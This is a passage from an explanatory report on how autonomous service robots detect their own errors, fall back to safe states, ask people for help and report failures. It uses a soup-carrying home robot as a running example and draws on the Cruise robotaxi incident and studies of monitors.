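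The same alarm can therefore justify different responses, depending on what the robot is carrying. In 1,000 trips, the monitor described earlier caught nine of the ten bad ones and raised about fifty false alarms. If every bad trip would splash the child, the probability of a splash after an alarm is about 15%. That is far above the threshold for soup but below the one for cold water, so a robot carrying water should continue. Without an alarm, the probability is still 0.106%, just under the threshold for soup. If the monitor caught only eight of the ten bad trips, this figure would be 0.21%, and under the rule the robot would have to intervene on every trip with soup, which means it should not carry soup past the child at all.

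The cost c must include any harm the response causes. If one hard stop in 500 spills soup on the child, that adds 1,000/500 = 2 units, which raises c from 1 to 3 and the threshold to 0.33%.

The rule needs a probability of harm, but most monitors output a score for task failure. Checking whether an estimate as low as 0.11% is accurate would take thousands of recorded trips. Designers can instead estimate the probability using expert judgement. In *Development of Safe Autonomous Mobile Service Robots using an Active Integrated Approach*, Ertle, Voos and Söffker propose a robot that multiplies severity by probability as it works, using general principles that engineers supply. One is that plastic near a heat source is dangerous. They assume that a plastic object melts if it touches a hot stove and is safe 50 cm away, and they interpolate, so at 20 cm the risk is 60% of its maximum. They expect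 such knowledge to be incomplete at first and suggest that a human supervisor could add to it.

### Choosing a response

The robot should choose the response with the highest net benefit, p × S × e − c. If slowing down prevents half the harm (e = 0.5) and c is 0.2 units, it is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.04%. Setting the bowl down becomes the better choice above 0.2%. Mild responses suit weak evidence because they cause little disruption when the alarm is false.

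Gathering information first can be better still. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the child is behind a chair, and that the trip has a 2% chance of burning her if she is there and is safe otherwise. The overall probability of a burn is then 0.2%. Setting the bowl down at once has a net benefit of 0.8 units. If the robot first turns its camera towards the chair, which reduces the benefit by 0.1 units, and sets the bowl down only if she is there, the net benefit is 1.6 units.

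Retrying and replanning mainly deal with task failures. *FrankenBot* (2025) describes a system that escalates through three levels. For problems its designers anticipated, short programs run a prepared response, such as locating an object again and repeating the grasp. If none of these programs detects the problem, a small language model looks for the cause and adds or rearranges steps. A larger vision-language model replans only if that is not enough. This order saves time, but a retry can repeat the mistake, so a second attempt to grasp the bowl is reasonable at the stove but not above the child's head.

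The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a robot spends on diagnosis may lead to a collision. It describes one method that avoids this delay by moving the robot back to an earlier safe state as soon as it stalls, without first working out why. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that testers measure the delay from the alarm until the stop or fallback takes effect, and report the last moment when intervening could still have prevented harm.

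### When stopping is dangerous

A safe state is one in which the robot can remain without harming anyone. For a robot vacuum cleaner, switching off the motors is usually enough. For the soup robot, even the way it stops matters. Steady braking tilts the surface of the soup, which rises at the front of the bowl by roughly

rise = radius × deceleration / gravity

In a bowl with a radius of 7.5 cm, gentle braking at 0.5 m/s² raises the soup by 0.4 cm, and hard braking at 3 m/s² raises it by 2.3 cm. Sloshing can raise it further.

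A robot lifting a patient cannot let go, and cutting its power could also drop the patient. The robot has to hold the patient's weight, for example with brakes that lock when power fails, and then lower the patient onto a bed. A two-legged robot needs power to stand, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop is meant to protect.

Agility Robotics, an American company that makes the humanoid Digit, reports in *Built for the Real World* that it once connected the robot to an external safety controller, and that Digit fell when communication between them failed. Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, this stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and only then cuts the power. Digit still had to work behind barriers.

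In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. When its sensors detect someone nearby, it can move out of the way, stop or sit down, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. A seated robot has less far to fall. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Agility's technology chief as saying that the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". The company is also adding a handheld stop device and sensors outside the robot, and plans to ship Digit 5 in 2027 (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*).

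These descriptions come from the manufacturer and don't measure how often the robot overlooks someone. According to the Bloomberg report, legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. Digit 5 is meant for factories and warehouses, and Agility argues that homes will require more advanced technology and stronger evidence. Sitting down would not suit every task. If the soup robot sat down beside the child, it could bring the hot bowl within her reach.

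Setting the bowl down seems a better fallback, but the robot needs somewhere to put it. In a similar example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot carrying a mug needs a suitable surface and a feasible way to reach it. After setting the mug down, the robot has to check that the area is clear and the mug is stable before it moves again. A designer could have the soup robot avoid routes that have no clear surface out of a child's reach, and keep track of the nearest one throughout the trip.

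### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her, and one of its front wheels ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

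| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect and see the taxi already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph |

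The woman survived with severe injuries, which the taxi's fallback made worse by pulling over after the car had stopped. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose a response according to the type of collision. After some collisions the car stayed where it was, but in many cases it pulled over to get out of traffic. The software wrongly classified this impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and stated that, with the update, the taxi would have remained stationary.

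The taxi was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects to the term because it refers only to a stable stop, which does not guarantee the lowest risk. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, which suggests that the parts worked as designed but the design was inadequate. Wei and colleagues class the case as a failure of reasoning, but perception also failed. A side camera captured the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not recognise them as part of a person.

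Under the intervention rule, even slight evidence that someone was under the taxi should have kept it still. If we assign blocking the lane a severity of 1 and dragging a person a severity of 1,000, moving is justified only when the probability that someone is under the car is below 0.1%. The taxi had just hit an object that its software treated as a possible pedestrian, so even 99% confidence in "side collision" would not have justified moving. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly. He thinks the car should have waited briefly for its remote assistants, a form of handover to a person.

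One monitor did help. The software responded to the wheel slip by stopping a manoeuvre that might have continued for up to 100 feet, although it never identified the cause. Similarly, after a bump it cannot explain, the soup robot could hold the bowl level and stay where it is until it has located the child.

### A simple controller in reserve

Learned policies are too complex for engineers to verify fully, but a program that only brakes gently and holds a bowl level can be simple enough to test thoroughly. The two-controller design, or Simplex architecture, uses both. The learned policy normally drives the robot. Many times a second, switching logic checks whether the simple program could still bring the robot to a safe state if the learned policy stayed in control until the next check. If not, the simple program takes over.

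For the soup robot, the check could compare the distance to the child with

switching distance = safety margin + robot's travel until it stops + child's travel in that time

Suppose the margin is 0.5 m, the logic runs every 0.1 seconds, the robot brakes at 0.5 m/s² and the child can run at 2 m/s. At a speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot needs up to 1.1 seconds to stop and travels 0.3 m, while the child covers 2.2 m. With the margin added, the simple controller must take over when the child is 3 m away. At half the speed, the distance is 1.8 m. Few kitchens have three metres of clear space, so the robot should already be moving slowly whenever a child is in the room, although she can still run into it after it stops.

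More complex robots need more complex checks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes one in which an algorithm calculates which states the robot could reach within a short time. If any of them is unsafe, a safety controller takes over from the learned controller.

The reserve controller also has to work when the main computer does not. Ertle and colleagues built a separate circuit board with its own batteries for a small wheeled robot. The main computer sends the board a regular pulse, or heartbeat, which slows if collision avoidance is responding late. The board disconnects the motors if the heartbeat stops, or if its own sensors detect that the robot is moving abnormally or tipping over. The board can tell from the heartbeat that the computer has crashed or become overloaded, but not that a computer running normally is steering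 the robot towards a child. Ertle and colleagues also caution that a fallback needs particular care when switching off the motors is not enough.

Two controllers provide little extra protection if the same fault affects both. *Physical AI* points out that errors in shared sensors, models or timing can invalidate both the decision to move and the fallback. If steam hides the child from the only camera, the policy keeps the robot moving and the switching logic detects no problem. Giving the simple controller its own distance sensor would reduce this risk. The safety controller and the sensors it depends on must also meet a specified level of reliability.

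### Filters that alter movements

A safety filter corrects individual movements instead of replacing the controller. It takes each movement that the policy proposes and finds the closest one that satisfies a safety rule. One common kind, the control barrier function, starts with a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe:

h = distance to the child − 0.5 m

The filter then limits how fast h can shrink, for example by at most 20% every 0.1 seconds. At a distance of 0.9 m, h is 0.4 m and the robot may approach at up to 0.8 m/s. At 0.6 m, h is 0.1 m and the limit is 0.2 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.5 m/s, the filter allows it at 0.9 m but reduces it to 0.2 m/s at 0.6 m. Slowing down gradually usually disturbs the soup less than stopping suddenly at a fixed boundary.

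The robot only has an estimate of the distance, so the filter should allow for error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a margin of 2.33σ covers all but 1% of overestimates:

h = estimated distance − 0.5 m − 2.33σ

With σ = 0.1 m and an estimated distance of 0.9 m, h falls to 0.17 m and the speed limit to about 0.33 m/s. If steam doubles σ, h becomes negative, and the robot has to move away from the child or stop. Greater uncertainty therefore slows the robot without a separate alarm. But the filter is reliable only if σ is accurate. If the detector misses the child entirely, the filter has no distance to use, and the robot can continue at full speed.

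Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, point out that such filters need precise models and explicit definitions of what counts as unsafe, which are often unavailable in open settings. Their system, FORTRESS, plans safe routes instead of filtering movements. It widens its safety distances to allow for one source of error, the robot's deviation from the planned path.

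A filter can also enforce safety rules written in words. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Safety Chip, which turns safety requirements into logical formulas that experts check and a separate program enforces. It kept a four-legged Spot robot safe as the number of rules grew, whereas the same planner without Safety Chip did not stay safe when it received the rules only in its prompt.

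### A fast alarm and a slower judgement

Filters and simple controllers react quickly but can't judge whether an unusual scene is dangerous. Language models can often do that, but they are slow. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, combined a fast alarm with a slow judgement in AESOP, a system they tested on drones. It works as follows:

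1. Twenty times a second, a novelty detector compares a small language model's features for a description of the scene with those stored from ordinary flights. It raises an alarm if the scene is less familiar than about 95% of those.
2. The alarm triggers a larger language model, which decides whether the drone can continue or should use one of its fallbacks, such as landing in a field.
3. While the larger model works, the drone follows a path that keeps every available fallback within reach. This usually makes it slow down.

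In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing area that the model chose. A planner that ignored the waiting time succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for an escape only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

Despite the 100% figure, the model can choose wrongly. In a separate test with written scenarios for an air taxi, the best model, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and called 10% of the harmless ones dangerous. The guarantee also holds only if the model answers in time. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, but GPT-4 with reasoning took 18.9 seconds on average in the team's timing tests. Newer models may be faster, but a designer still has to plan for the longest delay. A soup robot that slowed down within reach of an empty worktop could wait longer for an answer than a drone could.

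FORTRESS does more of the slow reasoning before any alarm. During normal operation, a vision-language model marks possible fallback locations, and a reasoning model lists general dangers such as "near human" or "high temperature". After an alarm, the software compares the description of each place with these dangers and plans a route that avoids the unsafe places. For example, it can treat a ladder as safe but a person on a ladder as a hazard.

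Ganai and colleagues tested this with descriptions that a four-legged robot had collected in a room under construction. The best version of their system, FORTRESS, identified 82% of the unsafe descriptions and 98% of the safe ones. The reasoning model o4-mini, which judged each description on the spot, identified all the unsafe ones but only 70% of the safe ones. FORTRESS has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, but near hot soup a missed hazard is far worse than a needless detour. Results also depended heavily on which model compared the descriptions. The model that did best on simulated road scenes reached only 0.66 on the real robot.

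*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) describes a household version. A fast model labels each camera image green, yellow or red. Red triggers an immediate response, while yellow sends the scene to a slower model for closer analysis. To save computation, the system checks one image a second while the label is green and five a second otherwise. One image a second is too slow to protect a running child, so the soup robot would still need a faster detector for people.

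### Planning for undetected failures

None of these responses helps if the gripper opens without warning. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, published in August 2026, therefore assume that some failures are inevitable and undetectable, and choose movements that limit the damage if one occurs. Hot soup is one of their examples. Their planner would minimise

Σ over time steps [movement cost + w × Σ P(contact if the robot fails) × severity]

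The inner sum covers every pairing of a hazard on the robot (its body, the object it carries and that object's contents) with a person or thing nearby. Unlike p in the intervention rule, P is calculated as if the failure had already happened. The formula does not include the probability of failure, so the designer has to allow for it when choosing the weight w.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate P for a dropped object using a view from above. They draw one box around the object and another around whatever is below it, then divide the area of overlap by the area of the smaller box. If half the bowl is over the child, P is 0.5. If the bowl is 10 cm to one side of her, P is zero, although falling soup would splash her. A designer would have to use a much larger box for the liquid.

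To study such failures, the team built a simulator called FailBench, which is unrelated to the benchmark of visual judges with the same name. The simulator can disable or weaken simulated motors, sensors and grippers at any moment, and it records what the robot then hits and how hard. The published experiment covers only dropped objects. A robot arm moved an object across a table along four paths. The team ran each path 60 times, with a 25% chance of a drop at a random moment. They gave fragile objects a severity of 10 and ordinary ones 2.

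| Path | Movement cost | Predicted impact | Total cost (w = 1) | Average impact in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the predictions generally agree with the simulation. The formula identified the safest and most harmful paths, but it greatly underestimated the impact on paths 1 and 2. With the weight they used, path 2 has the lowest total cost even though it did the most damage. Any weight between about 1.2 and 4.7 would have favoured path 3, which takes slightly more movement but did far less harm. With only about 15 drops expected per path, chance may explain part of the difference between prediction and simulation.

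No planner has used the formula yet, and the tests involved no people or liquids. The method also requires information about what every nearby object is and how easily it could be damaged. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could estimate this from images.

The soup robot can still use the idea without exact numbers, by holding the bowl on the side away from the child and not passing it over her. Nguyen and colleagues also propose applying the principle to whole tasks, for instance by fetching protective equipment before moving something fragile. The soup robot could put a secure lid on the bowl before leaving the stove.

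## Asking people for help and telling them about errors

A secure lid and a gentle stop protect the child, but the robot still has to deliver the soup. If steam hides the rug where she was playing, the robot can't tell whether she is still there by doing more computation, but her father could find out by looking. Whether the robot should ask him depends on what he can see, how soon he will answer and how carefully he will check.

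### Whom the robot can ask

The times in this table are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Person | What they can see | Time to answer | What they can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, such as a parent | The room, if they are in it | Seconds at home, minutes by phone | Where the child is and what the family wants, but rarely why the robot failed |
| Remote operator | The robot's camera images, perhaps its sensor readings | Seconds if already connected, otherwise longer | How to move the robot, but little about the family |
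| Technician | Logs and the inside of the robot | Hours or days | Why a part failed and whether the robot is fit for use |
| Bystander, such as a visitor | The room, including whatever is behind the robot | Seconds, if they notice | Obvious dangers, but not what the robot is trying to do |

Remote operators usually see through the robot's own cameras, so steam that hides the child from the software also hides her from them. A visitor in the doorway may see her at once but not know that the robot is about to turn.

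Some people cannot supervise a robot. A four-year-old who wants her dinner may say yes to any question, and she can't foresee that hot food from a tilted bowl will burn her. A person with dementia may forget that the robot is waiting, or answer confidently about a stove they don't remember turning on. The ability to supervise differs between people and can change from day to day. Designers cannot assume that a competent supervisor is at home, because households without one may have the most use for a robot.

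One sensible rule is that anyone may stop the robot, but only people the household has named may tell it to carry on. Restarting is restricted because a child who mistakenly tells the robot to carry on could be burned, whereas stopping it by mistake only delays dinner. If none of the named people answers, the robot stays in its safe state. The rule requires the robot to recognise who is speaking, and it can get that wrong too.

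### Remote operation at home: 1X's NEO

NEO, a humanoid from the Californian company 1X, tests whether families will accept remote operators. In the launch statement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from its first day in a home. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot "works autonomously by default". For a chore it hasn't learned, such as laundry, the owner can book a 1X employee, called an Expert, who sees through NEO's cameras and guides it. 1X uses the session to teach the robot. Owners can also steer NEO themselves with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset.

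Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. It therefore wouldn't be able to pick up the soup.

Owners set the hours when operators may take control and can bar them from steering the robot into rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. 1X also promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video. AiNews reports that the owner must consent each time an Expert connects and can end the session at any time, and that NEO's ear lights change colour while someone is steering it. Owners can opt out of sharing data to improve the robot, according to a company statement in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. But according to DroneXL (2025), Børnich told the *Wall Street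 Journal* that 1X can't improve the product without customers' data and that anyone taking delivery in 2026 must accept remote operators.

Reporters saw much less autonomy than 1X promises on NEO's product page. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in the *Wall Street Journal*'s October 2025 trial and that it sometimes falls over. The robot may have improved since then. But in July 2026, 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, an article on a Chinese technology site, cited *WIRED* as reporting that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in NEO's demonstration videos. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, argues that 1X should embrace remote operation and sell NEO as a body for remote workers, because homes are too cluttered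 and varied for today's autonomous humanoids.

Customers had probably not received any NEO robots by early November 2026. 1X took orders for 10,000 robots within five days of the launch. In April 2026, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) announced that the first robots off the production line were going mainly to the company's own staff for testing at home, and that customer deliveries would start that year. In October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра ran an article, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), with a headline announcing that humanoids had finally reached people's flats. But on 3 November, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" and reported the chief executive's promise that robots would reach homes before the end of the year.

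Neither the launch statement nor the April update gives an intervention rate (how often an operator has to take over). A useful rate would count booked sessions and unplanned rescues separately. Otherwise, a robot could seem reliable only because operators steer it through every difficult task.

### Booked help and rescue

1X describes Expert Mode as scheduled help with unfamiliar chores. Rescuing a robot during an error requires a much faster response. A bowl that slips from a height of 90 cm reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, before an operator can notice the call, connect and work out what is happening. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the robotaxi's collision, but by then the car was already dragging the woman. A remote operator can therefore help only after the robot has made itself safe. The operator can then decide, for example, how to get a stranded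 robot and its bowl out of a doorway.

Rescue also requires spare staff. Suppose each robot needs three minutes of help an hour. One operator can serve up to 20 robots if the company can schedule the help in advance. But if calls come at random, an operator with only ten robots is busy half the time, so about half the calls have to wait.

Privacy controls that work well for scheduled help can get in the way in an emergency. If someone has to consent to each connection, an operator can't help while the only adult is in the shower. Operators who are barred from the bedroom can't move a robot that gets stuck there, and blurring a child's face hides whether she is in pain. A household could agree in advance to let an operator connect when an alarm goes off, but then a stranger might see the family at its worst moments. 1X and its customers will have to choose between these harms, and families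 may reasonably choose differently.

### What an error report should contain

Whoever answers the call needs to know what failed, why, what the robot can still do and what it needs from them. The soup robot might say: "I have stopped two metres from the table. Steam is blocking my camera, so I can't tell whether Anna is on the rug. I can wait here or put the bowl on the worktop. Please check the rug and tell me which to do." NEO's ear lights can show that something needs attention, but not that someone needs to check the rug.

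Urgency should determine whether the robot asks for help or explains the problem first. If a bowl is slipping above a child named Anna, the robot should first say "Move Anna away" and explain afterwards.

A report should also separate measurements from guesses. If the robot measures a sudden drop in the load on its wrist, spilled soup is only one possible explanation. If the child is actually pushing the bowl up but the robot reports a spill, her father may fetch a cloth instead of pulling her away.

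### Explaining a failure and changing the plan

Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, joined self-assessment, dialogue and replanning in one system. Their wheeled Fetch robot collected parts for an assembly task and placed them in a carrier called a caddy. To cause failures, they wrapped a piece of plastic around one gripper finger or cut the power to the motors, without informing the software. The system works as follows:

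1. The robot records how often each action succeeds. It multiplies these rates to estimate a plan's chance of success, so five steps with a 98% success rate each give about 90%. This treats the steps as independent, which Thierauf and colleagues acknowledge is only an approximation.
2. It keeps separate records for different contexts, such as normal operation, a power failure or a jammed gripper. After each action, it compares the latest outcomes with these records and adopts the context that fits best.
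3. The new context changes the estimates for all actions, including ones the robot hasn't tried since the fault began.
4. The planner chooses the plan most likely to succeed. If this differs from the instruction, the robot explains the change.

When its gripper was jammed, the robot announced that it couldn't pick up the caddy but could scoop it, and then hooked and lifted it. In another demonstration, the gripper could still hold large objects, so the robot took the larger of two gears, although it normally preferred the smaller one because it was easier to grasp. Software that simply disabled grasping after a failure would have left the robot with no action to take.

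The second step can mislead the robot if the robot switches too soon. Suppose a working gripper fails on 2% of attempts and a jammed one on 98%. If only one trip in 1,000 involves a jam, the probability of a jam after one failure is still about 5%. It rises to 71% after two consecutive failures and 99% after three. Thierauf and colleagues made their robot quick to switch to keep the demonstrations short.

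Switching late is also a problem. Just after the researchers cut the motor power, the robot still estimated a 100% chance that it could drive to a part, because it hadn't tried to move since. It put its chance of fetching an object at zero only after commands had failed. A parent who asked before then would get a confident but false answer. The robot's explanations could also be useless, as in "I cannot fetch the screw because grasping does not grasp". It could name the jam only if someone had recorded and labelled that context beforehand.

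To find out which behaviour people prefer, Thierauf and colleagues showed 20 people online videos of five responses to the jammed gripper. The participants rated their trust in each robot on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Robot's response | Caddy lifted? | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without comment | No | 2.33 |
| Fails, then reports that it can't pick up the caddy | No | 2.73 |
| Fails, then adds that its gripper is jammed | No | 3.82 |
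| Warns that it can't pick up, then scoops when told to | Yes | 4.01 |
| Warns that it can't pick up, and scoops on its own initiative | Yes | 4.53 |

Participants trusted each of the last three robots significantly more than either of the first two. The comparison between the second and third rows is the most informative because those robots failed in the same way and differed only in their explanations. In the last two rows the robot also completed the task, so the higher scores may reflect its success as much as its honesty.

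The study doesn't show that explanations help people trust a robot only when they should. Every explanation in the videos was true, and the participants had already watched a researcher obstruct the gripper. Trust might have risen just as much after a fluent but false explanation. The difference between the last two robots was not statistically significant, but 20 people are too few to rule out a real preference. For hot soup, a designer should choose the robot that waits for permission, because a new way of lifting the bowl may create new dangers.

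### Faces, gaze and words as error signals

People can also alert a robot to errors. They frown, stare, laugh or shout when it does something unexpected, and software could treat these reactions as evidence of an error. This could reveal harm that task monitors are not built to detect. For example, a child scalded by soup would cry out even if the robot had delivered the bowl as instructed. Some reactions might even come before the harm, such as a gasp from the child's father.

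In laboratory studies, such reactions have been reliable signs of robot errors. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also holds in everyday surroundings. They put a coffee-making robot arm in a university corridor for about three weeks, with no researcher standing by. The robot made some programmed errors, such as leaving out the coffee capsule, and corrected them itself. It also made unplanned errors, which it didn't correct. The team analysed 39 visits by 49 people, alone or in groups of up to seven.

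People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors. The researchers identified these reactions by watching the videos and did not test any software for detecting them, so the figure is not a detection rate. Many of the same reactions also occurred when nothing had gone wrong.

| Reaction | Share of errors that drew it | Share of visits with it apart from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
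| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

The two columns count different things, so they allow only a rough comparison. Even so, a smile is almost useless as a sign of error, while a grimace is good evidence but accompanied only about one error in five. Helping the robot was common and specific to errors, but helping near a moving arm puts the person's hands at risk. The coffee robot paused whenever its camera detected a hand in its workspace.

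In a laboratory, a participant usually faces the robot alone and can't easily walk off. In the corridor, people filmed the robot, looked at their phones and talked to friends and passers-by, and any of these could make them smile or look away. People also reacted to the robot because it was new to them. Some mistook correct behaviour for an error, for instance when the robot stacked two cups so the coffee wouldn't burn anyone's fingers.

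Groups gave more useful information than single visitors, but also more irrelevant speech. They volunteered details about 96% of errors, compared with 15% for single visitors. One person remarked that the robot had "just bonked a camera", a fault that a robot might not detect itself. But groups also produced about four irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with 0.1 from single visitors. Stiber and colleagues suggest using gaze to work out what a person is reacting to, and giving more weight to reactions that several people share. They have not yet tested either idea in the corridor.

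Reactions are also slow, beginning 18.8 seconds on average after the error first became visible. The delays varied widely, so a few very late reactions may account for much of that average, but a trip carrying soup may last only 30 seconds. People sometimes caused further errors when they tried to help, because the robot couldn't recognise what they had done, and they then blamed the robot. A service robot should therefore look at the scene again after anyone touches the robot or its load.

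### Asking too often and too seldom

When a robot asks before every step, people stop thinking about their answers. If "yes" is right 98 times out of 100, a father who always says yes without looking will seldom notice a mistake, and he will say yes when the child is on the rug. He may also switch the monitor off. A family would soon lose patience with a robot that asked as often as KnowNo did in its tests. But if a robot seldom asks, people take its silence as a sign that all is well and stop watching it.

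In the corridor study, seven people came back to the coffee robot, and three of them began walking away, reading or looking at their phones while it worked. After several errors in one visit, people disengaged in 46% of cases and stepped in to help in 69%, and some did both. The samples are small and come from people who wanted coffee, not parents guarding a child, but they suggest that a robot can't rely on its user's attention after the first few days.

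The robot can allow for this by treating a question as one more response under the intervention rule. If S is again the severity of the harm, q the cost of interrupting someone, and r the probability that the harm still happens after their answer, then

expected cost of asking = q + r × S

Suppose that carrying the soup past the rug has a 1% chance of burning the child. With a severity of 1,000 for a burn, as before, the expected loss is 10 units for carrying on and 2 for setting the bowl down. Asking the father a question adds 0.3 units. If he looks carefully and the risk falls to 0.1%, the expected loss from asking is 1.3 units, so asking is the best choice. If he answers without looking up and the risk falls only to 0.5%, the expected loss from asking is 5.3 units, and the robot should put the bowl down instead.

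Better questions can keep r low. For example, the robot can ask Anna's father "Where is Anna?", which makes him look, instead of "May I go on?", which he may answer by reflex. It can also ask only when its estimates have changed, as in event-triggered self-assessment.

Trust scores are a poor guide to whether a robot has found the right balance. In the online study by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, confidence reports helped people avoid craters, but their trust barely changed. In the study by Thierauf and colleagues, explanations raised trust, but participants made no decisions that could turn out badly. Designers should measure whether people step in when the robot is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, and keep measuring after the novelty wears off.

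A robot can ask less by learning, as the TNO robot does when it reuses people's answers. Suppose the soup robot asks every evening which bowl is Anna's, and each question is a burden of 0.3 units. A single session in which the family shows it all their bowls might be a burden of 3 units, equal to ten dinners of questions, and every later dinner would be a net saving. Similarly, the operator's work in one of NEO's Expert sessions is supposed to make the next session unnecessary.

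The robot must also record how long each answer stays valid. The blue bowl may be Anna's for years, but an answer that the rug is empty can be outdated within seconds.

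## How much risk a self-monitor removes

Suppose the soup robot makes an error that would burn the child. The monitor protects her only if it catches the error, the alarm comes in time, and the response works, whether the robot slows down, sets the bowl down or asks her father.

remaining risk = original risk × (1 − d × t × r) + risk added by the responses

A self-monitor removes a share of the risk equal to d × t × r, where d is the share of dangerous errors it catches, t is the share of caught errors for which the alarm comes in time, and r is the share of timely alarms after which the response works. If d = 90%, t = 60% and r = 80%, the monitor removes 43% of the risk, so more than half remains. Perfect detection would raise the share removed to only 48%, while earlier alarms (t = 90%) would raise it to 65%.

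Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed reporting how much risk a monitor removes, how much remains, and how much performance is lost (the availability cost). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a vision network for landing aircraft, which made errors on about 20% of test images. Three kinds of monitor, used together, correctly rejected about half the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3.

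### Whether the alarm comes in time

Published detection rates can make monitors look better than they are. In many tests, a successful run ends when the task is done, while a failed run continues to a time limit. In these tests, an alarm that goes off whenever a run takes unusually long will catch most failures without any information about the scene.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared such a clock with FIPER, the monitor that combines novelty with uncertainty, on FIPER's own five tasks. The clock's balanced accuracy matched or exceeded FIPER's on four of them, including one where it scored 0.971 against FIPER's 0.712. But a soup robot with this clock would report a spill only after the trip had overrun, long after the soup had hit the child. FIPER compared better on time-weighted accuracy, where the clock never significantly beat it. Li and colleagues still caution that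 useful warning at the onset of a failure has not been established.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot that failed a task could still have succeeded from an earlier point. They saved the full state of a simulated robot every few steps, then reran the task several times from each saved state. They called a state recoverable if the estimated chance of success was at least 50%. Of 66 failures by one policy, 14 included a recoverable state when the robot simply carried on. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the robot froze, let go if necessary, drew back and tried again, raised this to 34. In the other 32, neither response reached the 50% threshold from any saved state.

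For the 34 recoverable failures, the median last chance to recover came at step 64 of 220. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for a while, caught 88% of failures, but on average not until step 133. The scripted recovery made outcomes worse in some settings. With one weakened policy, it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

A robot that can no longer deliver the soup may still be able to avoid spilling it. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with an arm that carried objects on a flat plate at top speed. They replayed each run that ended in a drop and pressed the emergency stop halfway through. If that saved the object, they tried stopping later, and otherwise earlier, until they found the last moment when stopping still worked. Designers could use the same method to find the deadline for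 stopping a robot carrying a bowl of cold water. *CheckVLA* (2026) adds that the corrected movement, not just the alarm, has to start before the deadline.

### A time budget for the soup robot

When a child runs towards the robot, the deadline depends on how far away she is. This budget assumes that the monitor reads the policy's features, so it gets new data only when the policy runs.

| Stage | Fast graphics processor | Cheaper graphics processor |
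|---|---|---|
| Camera captures and delivers an image | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Next run of the network starts and finishes (worst case) | 0.18 s | 0.64 s |
| Monitor waits for two more high readings | 0.20 s | 0.67 s |
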